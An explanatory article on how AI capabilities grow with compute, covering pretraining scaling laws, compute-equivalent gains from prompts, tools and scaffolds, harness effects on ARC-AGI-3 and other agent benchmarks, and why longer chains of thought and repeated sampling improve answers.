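# Capability gains from post-training and inference-time compute

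## What do pretraining scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. How well it performs a task depends on the compute (the amount of computation) used to train it and on what people do with it afterwards. Developers train it further on selected material. Users write better prompts, connect it to a web browser or a code interpreter, or let it work for longer before it has to answer. Researchers call all of these post-training enhancements, even those that leave the model itself unchanged, and some bring large gains at a small fraction of the original training cost. The size of these gains also matters outside the laboratories, because many forecasts of AI progress and several laws use training compute as a measure. This practice goes back to scaling laws, a set of regularities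 in pretraining, the first phase of training.

### Three kinds of compute

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that came next slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents but often follows instructions poorly. Post-training is all the training after that. In fine-tuning, developers continue the same process on examples they have chosen. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Inference is the use of the finished model.

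Compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained in 2022 on 1.4 trillion tokens, therefore took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train. Using a trained model takes only the two FLOP per parameter for prediction, so a thousand-token answer from Chinchilla takes about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP. Roughly four billion such answers use as much compute as the training run.

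Pretraining compute, RL compute (which covers generating the attempts as well as learning from them) and inference compute should therefore be counted separately. Inference compute rises with every token a model writes, so it is much higher for reasoning models, which developers train by RL to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate working, before the answer. In *The Scaling Series*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares more training to extra years of schooling for an employee, and more inference to extra time on each piece of work.

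### Loss against compute

A pretraining scaling law predicts a model's loss on a test text. At each position in the text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 400 for the right token, and a loss of 3 to about 1 in 20.

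Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained Transformers (the network design behind most language models) with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Provided that they split the compute $C$ well between a larger model and more training, the loss followed a power law:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The constant $C_c$, about $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, has no fundamental meaning and depends on how text is tokenized. The exponent matters because it determines how much the loss falls as compute grows. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.05} \approx 0.966$, a 3.4% reduction. Ten times the compute reduces it by 11%.

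Ord calculates in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ (about a million) times the compute, because $(2^{20})^{-0.05}$ is exactly one half. Consistent with this, the loss in the 2020 plots falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-1}$ petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP). The next halving would take another factor of a million. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy.

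Two years after Kaplan's paper, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this recipe split the compute badly. Kaplan's team had advised putting most of any increase into model size: for ten times the compute, a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the tokens. But they had used one learning-rate schedule (the plan by which the corrections shrink as training proceeds) for every run. Readings taken partway through such a run overstate the loss that a shorter, properly scheduled run would reach, and this tilted the comparison towards bigger models. With over 400 new models, and schedules fitted to the length of each run, Hoffmann's team concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their formula has a term for each, plus a floor:

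$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $E$ the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Since $C \approx 6ND$, choosing the split fixes the loss for any budget, and the best split turns out to be about 20 tokens per parameter. $N$ and $D$ then each grow with the square root of $C$. With the values that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, obtained when they refitted the formula ($E$ = 1.82, $\alpha$ = 0.35, $\beta$ = 0.37), loss against compute is approximately

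$$L(C) \approx 1.82 + \frac{k}{C^{0.18}}$$

with $k$ a constant. The floor changes the picture a good deal. Chinchilla's size and data give a predicted loss of 1.97. A hundred times the compute brings it to 1.89, and no amount brings it to half. The part above the floor, though, halves with roughly every fiftyfold increase.

Returns therefore look very poor or just poor depending on whether one tracks total loss or its distance from the floor. Forethought's essay treats the bend in the Chinchilla curve as further bad news, because total loss falls more slowly than a power law predicts. Kaplan's team had suggested that distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it could be a significant improvement in quality. Both readings fit the same runs. The millionfold figure fairly describes the range that Kaplan's team measured but is misleading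 for large models already close to the floor.

### Reading a logarithmic axis

Most charts of AI performance against compute have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by ten. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test with 1 unit of compute, 50% with 10, 60% with 100 and 70% with 1,000. The four points lie on a straight line and look like steady progress, but the three gains take 9, 90 and 900 extra units of compute, so each equal gain takes ten times as much extra compute as the last. OpenAI's launch charts for o1, its first reasoning model, have this form.

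Kaplan's plots use logarithmic scales on both axes, so a power law appears as a straight line. It is even harder here to judge by eye how fast the loss falls, because plotting software stretches each axis to fill the frame. As Forethought's essay points out, the line runs from corner to corner whether the exponent is large or tiny, and in these plots the loss covers only about half an order of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten) while the resources cover many. Readers have to use the numbers on the axes to work out the exponent.

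If a better method shifts the whole line one gridline to the left, it reaches every score with a tenth of the compute, but the compute needed for the next gain still multiplies by ten. Ord describes algorithmic progress in pretraining this way. He cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, and notes that this lowers the constant factor but doesn't improve how quality scales with compute.

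None of this shows whether the spending is worth it. Ord acknowledges that a model's practical value may rise much faster than its test score, and that companies had a lot of room to scale up. By the figures he uses, training GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about $4 \times 10^{21}$, $3 \times 10^{23}$ and $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, respectively.

### From loss to capability

Kaplan's formula predicts that the five-thousandfold increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 should have reduced the loss by about a third. The difference in what the two models can do seems much larger than that to almost anyone who has used both. Kaplan's team had already written that someone would need to check whether lower loss improves performance on real language tasks, and that a smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in that performance.

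On average, lower loss brings better performance. Hoffmann's team compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an older model trained with the same compute budget. Chinchilla had the lower loss and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, and worse on four. Predicting a particular ability from loss is harder.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied how scores become less predictable at each step of their calculation, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They started with the log-probability of the correct answer to each question, the quantity closest to the loss. On a benchmark of school science questions, this log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40%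 when they considered only the listed options and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

The loss formula cannot predict accuracy because accuracy also depends on how probability moves among the wrong options, and the formula has no term for that. Suppose a small model gives 2% to the right option and 1% to the most tempting wrong one, and a larger model gives 4% and 5%. The larger model has the lower loss on that question but gets it wrong. The models in this study had at most 13 billion parameters and the tests were all multiple-choice, so the numbers do not carry over to current systems writing code. The same mechanism probably applies to those systems, since long tasks put many more steps between the probability of a token and a pass or fail.

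Forecasters who want a measure closer to practical work often use the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and estimates how an agent's success rate falls as the human completion time rises. The horizon is the human completion time at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the agent itself runs.

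Pretraining scaling laws also leave out everything that happens after pretraining. A better prompt, a calculator, or ten thousand tokens of reasoning instead of ten may substantially change a finished model's score on a mathematics test, but $N$, $D$ and $C$ stay the same, so the formula gives the same loss. Hoffmann and colleagues did mention that a smaller model would need less compute for fine-tuning and inference, but their calculation minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute and does not include those later uses.

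### When a curve deserves to be called a law

Pretraining scaling laws are empirical regularities, and scientists have long disagreed about which regularities should be called laws. Kleiber proposed in 1932 that metabolic rate grows with the 3/4 power of body mass, but biologists still disagree over whether the exponent is 3/4 or 2/3, according to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024). Kaplan's team had no solid theory for the curves they found in language models, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the reason for the power law as an open question. Without a theory, trust in these curves has to come from the data. Four tests are useful for any curve of performance against compute: how many orders of magnitude the measurements cover, whether the curve predicts runs that weren't used to fit it, whether it still holds when methods change, and whether researchers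 agree on what its axes measure.

Pretraining scaling laws fit a very wide range of compute, eight orders of magnitude in Kaplan's case, but they are less reliable when extrapolated beyond the data. Kaplan's team calculated that their equations would contradict one another by about $10^4$ petaflop-days, or $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, to within a factor of ten. GPT-4 used well over that amount. Hoffmann's team found that the first, middle and last thirds of their best runs gave different slopes. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling, found that only 13 report training models above two billion parameters and that the field has no consensus on how far one may extend a fitted curve.

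From the small runs, Hoffmann's team estimated that the best model to train with Gopher's compute would have 40 to 70 billion parameters instead of Gopher's 280 billion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%. This is good but not clean evidence, because they also changed the optimiser (the algorithm that makes the corrections) and had only these two runs at large scale. In a smaller, cleaner trial at $10^{21}$ FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the best size under their analysis, beat one with 4.7 billion, the best size under Kaplan's equations.

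Every re-analysis has confirmed the fall in loss, but the recommended split of compute between model size and training data changed completely between 2020 and 2022. The 2022 formula, from the Chinchilla paper, was fitted incorrectly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the paper's two other methods gave 20. Besiroglu and colleagues traced most of the error to fitting software that had stopped too early, and their refit gave 20. The original error margins were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required some 600,000 training runs and the Chinchilla team had probably done fewer than 500. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the figure of 20 held under all three ways of reading them.

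The axes are ambiguous too. Researchers mean the same thing by loss, or nearly so, but they count parameters and FLOP differently. Kaplan's team left out the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, and Hoffmann's team included it. In one re-analysis, that choice alone changed the fitted exponent for model size from 0.135 to 0.366. Of the papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 15 do not explain how they counted parameters or FLOP. When the vertical axis shows a benchmark score, researchers also have to agree on the test, the prompt, the number of tokens the model may use per attempt (its token budget), and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns.

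## How much do prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning add to a finished model?

Pretraining formulas don't measure the gain from a better prompt or a calculator, so researchers need another measure. Benchmark scores don't work well for this, because a ten-point gain on a mathematics test may represent a very different amount of progress from a ten-point gain on a reading test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, which is the extra training compute a model without the enhancement would have needed to reach the same score. They based their estimates on other researchers' published results and ran no experiments of their own.

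### Five kinds of enhancement

Davidson's team sorted the techniques into five kinds, which often overlap.

Tool enhancements teach a model to use outside software. To make WebGPT, researchers recorded people answering questions with a web browser and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,200 of these demonstrations.

Prompting enhancements change only the text that goes into the model. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples before the question. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples include the working, and the model writes out its own steps before answering.

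Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise the model's work on tasks with several parts. AutoGPT, which was popular in 2023, prompted GPT-4 to list sub-tasks, rank them, save them to memory and carry them out. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) has the model try several actions at each step, tests the code the model writes, and continues from the most promising attempt.

Solution-choice enhancements have the model produce many answers, then pick one by majority vote or with a verifier, a model trained to judge whether an answer is correct.

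Data enhancements improve the material for fine-tuning. In one example, a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, an interpreter ran the solutions, and researchers fine-tuned the model on those that worked.

### Converting a gain into training compute

Davidson and colleagues call their unit the compute-equivalent gain, and its definition has four steps. Measure the score $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, with that compute split as well as possible between size and data. Add the enhancement and measure the new score $p^*$. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model of the same family would need to reach $p^*$ without the enhancement. The gain is then

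$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means that the enhanced model matches an ordinary one that took five times as much compute to train.

The difficult part is $C'$, since hardly anyone can afford to train a larger model just to find out. Davidson's team usually looked for a larger, ordinary model that the smaller, enhanced one had already beaten. Their estimate for Toolformer, a model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools, is a good example. Toolformer started from GPT-J, which took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train. GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$. Toolformer nevertheless scored higher than GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. An ordinary model would therefore need more compute than GPT-3 had to match it, and the gain is at least

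$$\frac{3.1 \times 10^{23}}{1.5 \times 10^{22}} \approx 20$$

Toolformer's fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 260 million tokens in total. At six FLOP per parameter per token and six billion parameters, that is roughly $10^{19}$ FLOP, less than a thousandth of GPT-J's training compute. The same fine-tuning helped much less on other tasks. On general question answering, Toolformer beat a model with only seven times its compute, and in translation it showed no significant improvement, although it had a translation tool.

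When they could find no such pair of models, Davidson's team fitted a curve of benchmark score against compute and read $C'$ from it. They did this for a change in how OpenAI researchers trained a verifier for mathematics. Earlier verifiers had learned only from whether the final answer was right. For the new one, people marked each step of the reasoning, and the score rose by about 8 percentage points. With the older kind of verifier, a model that had about 200 times as much pretraining compute scored 72% where the smaller one scored 52%. If the score rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, 20 points correspond to a factor of 200, so 8 points correspond to

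$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

The two 8s match by coincidence, since one is in percentage points and the other is a multiple of compute. Because the improvement is in the exponent, the result depends heavily on how steeply scores rise with compute. If 200 times the compute had added only 10 points, the same 8-point improvement would have been equivalent to using about 70 times the compute.

### The 2023 estimates

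The table gives one example of each kind of enhancement, with the estimates by Davidson and colleagues.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | WebGPT, a model with a web browser | over 13 on long-form questions | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, about 2 on two others | none | 5 to 50 times |
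| Scaffolding | LATS | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Solution choice | A verifier picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on mathematics word problems | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on self-written puzzles | over 22 on programming | about 0.04% | unchanged |

Most of the surveyed techniques had gains above 5, and some above 20, with fine-tuning that typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Epoch AI's summary of the same title gives this as 5 to 20 times more training compute at under 1% of the cost. The 1% figure excludes labour and the inference compute in the last column, which is sometimes large. LATS, for example, uses about 80 times the compute on each problem because it tries five options at each of up to eight steps and calls the model twice for every option. A single user can easily afford this, but a company answering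 millions of questions may not be able to.

These numbers are for models from 2023 and earlier, and they are probably too high for the typical task. When a benchmark had several pairs of models to compare, Davidson's team normally used the pair with the highest gain. The original researchers had also chosen which benchmarks to publish and had reason to choose flattering ones.

A large gain can also mean that more compute does little on that benchmark. For example, Google fine-tuned its Minerva model on carefully cleaned scientific papers. On a hard mathematics benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version beat the ordinary 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so the gain was at least 67-fold. Fitting a straight line gave an estimate of 1,700-fold, or 1.2 million-fold when Minerva also took a majority vote over many answers. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausible and suspected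 that a straight line was the wrong fit. On easier word problems, the same method gave gains of 5 and 6.

The definition requires a well-trained comparison model, but many of the comparison models were undertrained. PaLM's largest version was trained on 780 billion tokens, about 1.4 per parameter, when the best ratio is about 20. A better-trained model of that size would have scored higher without the enhancement, so the gain would have looked smaller. Davidson's team checked this for chain-of-thought prompting, which had a gain of about 9 on word problems with PaLM. With data from a newer family of models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks. The method failed on an eighth because the 175-billion-parameter model scored worse than the 52-billion one. The newer benchmarks also involved less mathematics, where written reasoning helps most, so PaLM's undertraining probably explains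 only part of the fall.

The unit does not apply to some scaffolds. One group connected GPT-4 to web search and laboratory robots, and the system planned and carried out chemical syntheses. A model without tools cannot do this however much compute is used to train it, so there is no $C'$ to estimate.

Gains also may not multiply when enhancements are combined. If a tool and a prompt are each worth a factor of 10, using both might be worth a factor of 100, or not much more than 10. Davidson's team suspected that returns diminish when several enhancements serve the same task, but they found few studies that reported results for enhancements both separately and together. AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, provides some evidence. Its developers added six techniques, one at a time, to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two techniques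 account for most of the rise, and three lowered the score slightly when added.

One of the larger gains in the survey was calculated by multiplying two others. OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations and then training it with RL on human preferences. Judged by how often people preferred its answers, the demonstrations were worth more than a 30-fold increase in training compute and the RL more than a further 130-fold, which Davidson's team combined into a gain of over 3,900. The largest model in that comparison used only about 130 times as much compute as the smallest, so the total couldn't be checked against any model in the set. The RL also trained InstructGPT to give answers people prefer, which is what the comparison measured. On many other language benchmarks, InstructGPT showed little or no gain over GPT-3.

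In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same unit to reasoning models. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT series and located o1's scores on it. Compared with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, o1 had a gain of about 9 on a test of advanced science questions, although its training probably took less than 20% more compute. For Anthropic's Claude models, the gain ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. These estimates include the effects of both the extra training and the longer answers it produces, and the researchers had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. They found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined.

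### Forecasting future enhancements

If people keep finding better enhancements, a model will be able to do more two years after its release than on the day it came out, even without being retrained from scratch. This matters most when a developer publishes a model's parameters or someone steals them, because the developer can no longer control what others add. Davidson's team thought majority voting and similar tricks might be one-time improvements, but that tools, agent designs and fine-tuning data could still improve a lot. They also noted that larger models often benefit more than smaller ones, as with chain-of-thought prompting, so new enhancements may start to work as models grow.

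Eli and Joel, two researchers who worked with SaferAI, which does quantitative risk assessments of advanced models, tried to turn this expectation into a rate. They extended the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues to estimate how fast the compute-equivalent gain from enhancements grows. They describe their results as very rough and partly guesswork, and mainly conclude that the available data cannot support a good forecast. They wanted experiments that would measure how well enhancements combine and test dangerous abilities directly instead of inferring them from an average gain across tasks. A forecast of this kind also needs repeated measurements of one model, with better enhancements each year, but the survey contains only one measurement of each technique, on a different model each time.

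### Scaffold comparisons in 2026

More recent studies fix the model, change the scaffold and report the difference in score, which avoids having to estimate $C'$. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require web searches, files and multi-step reasoning. Starace published the hypotheses before collecting the data. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The planner-actor-rater scaffold assigns planning, acting and reviewing to separate roles. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan before it can use any tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

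The largest gap was on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold. These scores exclude attempts that hit a fault in the provider's software, and counting those as failures shrinks the gap from 28 percentage points to 14. The gap also partly reflects the tools, since the ReAct version had a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The other two scaffolds had the same tools as each other and helped Opus by similar amounts, which could mean that the tools mattered a good deal or that planning helps in general.

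Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, and the results only partly support this. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank as the Claude models got stronger, from 25 points for Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions it did not shrink consistently, at 26, 22 and 28 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. A scaffold can also hurt performance, as when Haiku scored just 22.6% on the easier questions with the planner-then-executor scaffold. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the results may not hold for normal use.

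The evidence from programming is similarly mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent scaffolds, collected published scores for the same models in different coding scaffolds. GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, which the survey groups together, ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The gap between scaffolds appears to shrink as models improve, but different groups produced the scores under different conditions. The gap was wider on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold.

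*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a newer version of that benchmark, tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold's small share is compatible with the earlier result, because each attempt either passes or fails, so even a large difference in average score explains little of the variation. If a model solved 45% of the tasks in one scaffold and 55% in another, the scaffold would explain just 1%. A share of 0.3% would fit a difference of five or six points between two scaffolds in which about half the tasks are solved, and one of the three models did lose 5.8 to 7.5 points in its worst scaffold. The scaffold had a clearer effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold with a single command-line tool and 1.3 million in one with separate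 tools for reading, searching and editing.

Small studies can easily exaggerate these effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, and GPT-4o's success rate varied by 27 percentage points, or four tasks, between them. When the researchers repeated one combination of model and scaffold with identical settings, its score rose from 73% to 87%, a change half as large as the difference between scaffolds.

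Scaffolds can also change which model ranks first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, though the second estimate is very uncertain and could be as high as 0.58. The same problem affects METR's time horizons. According to Starace, METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of their models, did less for the rest, and regard the published horizons as lower bounds.

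### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score compares the number of actions used with the number that people need. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness (scaffold) and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

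The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in what the model can retain. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model receives everything it needs to solve the game and selects which notes to carry forward, but its hidden reasoning does not carry over between requests. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and uses OpenAI's compaction feature, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue from it.

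Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why this matters. It reported that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens.

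Astra's better score cost about \$19,000, and its worse score cost about \$26,000. The two headline scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, but the gap is about as large when the settings match. At maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter and 62.7% without it. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it. On the games it solved both ways, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. The large gains in the 2023 survey often required many times more inference compute, whereas here a better scaffold reduced the compute used.

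This is strong evidence that one finished model can get two very different scores with no change to its training. It also suggests the Standard figure greatly understates what Astra can do for a customer, because any developer can turn on the same features. The size of the effect is less certain, since a score of 99.9% is too close to the maximum to show how much more the adapter might have added on harder games.

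The two scores don't show that OpenAI's progress came from the scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. The fair comparison, with the Standard harness for both, is 62.7% to 7.8%, still a very large improvement. OpenAI's experiment with Sol also suggests that the scaffold alone doesn't explain the progress, since similar memory features raised the older model's score only to 38.3% on the public games. ARC Prize doesn't treat 99.9% as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work.

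OpenAI recommends evaluating models with the settings it uses in its own products. ARC Prize prefers the minimal, shared interface because it allows a consistent comparison between companies, and because it believes a future AGI should manage without anything more. ARC Prize treats performance with a provider's own features as a separate question, and now intends to publish both kinds of result. The adapter score is more relevant for estimating what people can get out of a finished model.

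Larger claims about scaffolds need more care. In August 2026, NVIDIA reported that Claude Opus 5 had completed all 183 levels of the public games inside AVO, an agent system with long-term memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a verified score of 30.16%. NVIDIA warns against crediting AVO with the 70-point difference, because its run used a different reasoning setting and a different evaluation setup. The choice of games also matters: with the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on ARC Prize's leaderboard.

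## Why does computing for longer improve a model's answers?

Several enhancements in the 2023 survey multiplied the inference compute per answer. A system can use that compute to extend a single chain of thought, to generate many complete answers and select one, or to search over unfinished answers. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* against treating these methods as a single "budget", because they use different amounts of compute and fail in different ways. Tool-using agents and groups of agents combine them.

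### A chain of thought adds serial steps

A Transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. The calculations within a layer run in parallel, and only later layers can use their results, so the number of layers limits how many successive steps the model can do in one pass. Some problems need more steps, such as repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after dividing by 11. Starting from 7, the results are 5, 3, 9 and 4. Each depends on the one before, and researchers conjecture that the general version of this problem has no shortcut. If they are right, a network with a few dozen layers can't do thousands of rounds in one pass. But if it writes each remainder down as a token, that token becomes part of the input for the next pass, and each pass has to do only one round.

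*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this intuition for networks of fixed depth that store numbers with a fixed number of digits. Without a chain of thought, such a network cannot determine whether most of the bits in a long string are ones, but with $T$ tokens of chain of thought it can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can. The team also trained Transformers on four synthetic tasks, three of which, including repeated squaring, appear to need serial work. On those three, networks without a chain of thought had to be very deep or failed altogether, while networks with one succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

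*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain of thought adds little power if its length grows with the logarithm of the input length, but adds much more on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input. For an input of 1,000 tokens, the first chain would have about ten steps and the second about a thousand. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that, with no limit on length, a Transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by using the tokens it has written as memory. These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them, and some of the comparisons rest on unproven conjectures in complexity theory.

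Researchers found that writing out steps improves a model's answers before they had a theory of why. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave PaLM eight examples with written-out working. PaLM then reached the highest accuracy reported until then on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, ahead of a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier. Li's team thought that learning a method from the examples did not fully explain the gain. The bare instruction "let's think step by step" also helps, as do examples that contain incorrect reasoning, so writing out steps seems to help in itself.

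*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) supports this with a more controlled test. Models received a table of trials with up to 16 on/off variables and a rule, such as "the output is on when exactly one of the two is on". They had to find which two variables the rule applied to, out of 120 possible pairs when there were 16 variables. When DeepSeek V3 had to reply with the answer alone, its accuracy quickly fell towards chance or zero as the number of variables grew. When it could write out its reasoning, it did much better, though it still lost some accuracy on the "exactly one" rule and its opposite. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, stayed almost perfect throughout. The comparison between the two V3 runs is more informative, because R1 was also trained differently.

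Developers can also lengthen a chain crudely, without RL. When s1, a 2025 model, produced the marker that ends its text, its developers replaced the marker with the word "Wait", which made the model carry on reasoning (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025, *Let Me Think!*).

Long chains take more work than the figure of two FLOP per parameter per token suggests, because the model also attends to all the earlier tokens each time it generates a new one. The work of attention roughly quadruples when the chain doubles in length. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included the work of fetching the earlier tokens from memory and found that, beyond 4,096 tokens, attention took 10 to 1,000 times as much work as the calculations with the model's parameters. Small models are proportionally more affected. Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 GB but needs another 3.5 GB to keep track of 32,000 tokens,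 while Qwen3-32B, which is fifty times larger, needs 8 GB for the same text. On competition mathematics, only the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters benefited much from chains longer than 10,000 tokens.

### Many attempts raise the chance that one is right

A model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so two attempts at the same problem usually differ. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

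$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem only 2% of the time, its chance of solving it at least once is $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$ in ten attempts and $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$ in a hundred. The chance passes one half at the 35th attempt. This increase comes entirely from the extra attempts, since the model's success rate on each one is still 2%.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using it on a benchmark average greatly overestimates how many problems repeated attempts will solve. Suppose that a model has a 4% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 2%, but a hundred attempts solve only about 49% of the problems, not the 87% that the formula predicts from the average, because more attempts help only with problems that the model sometimes gets right.

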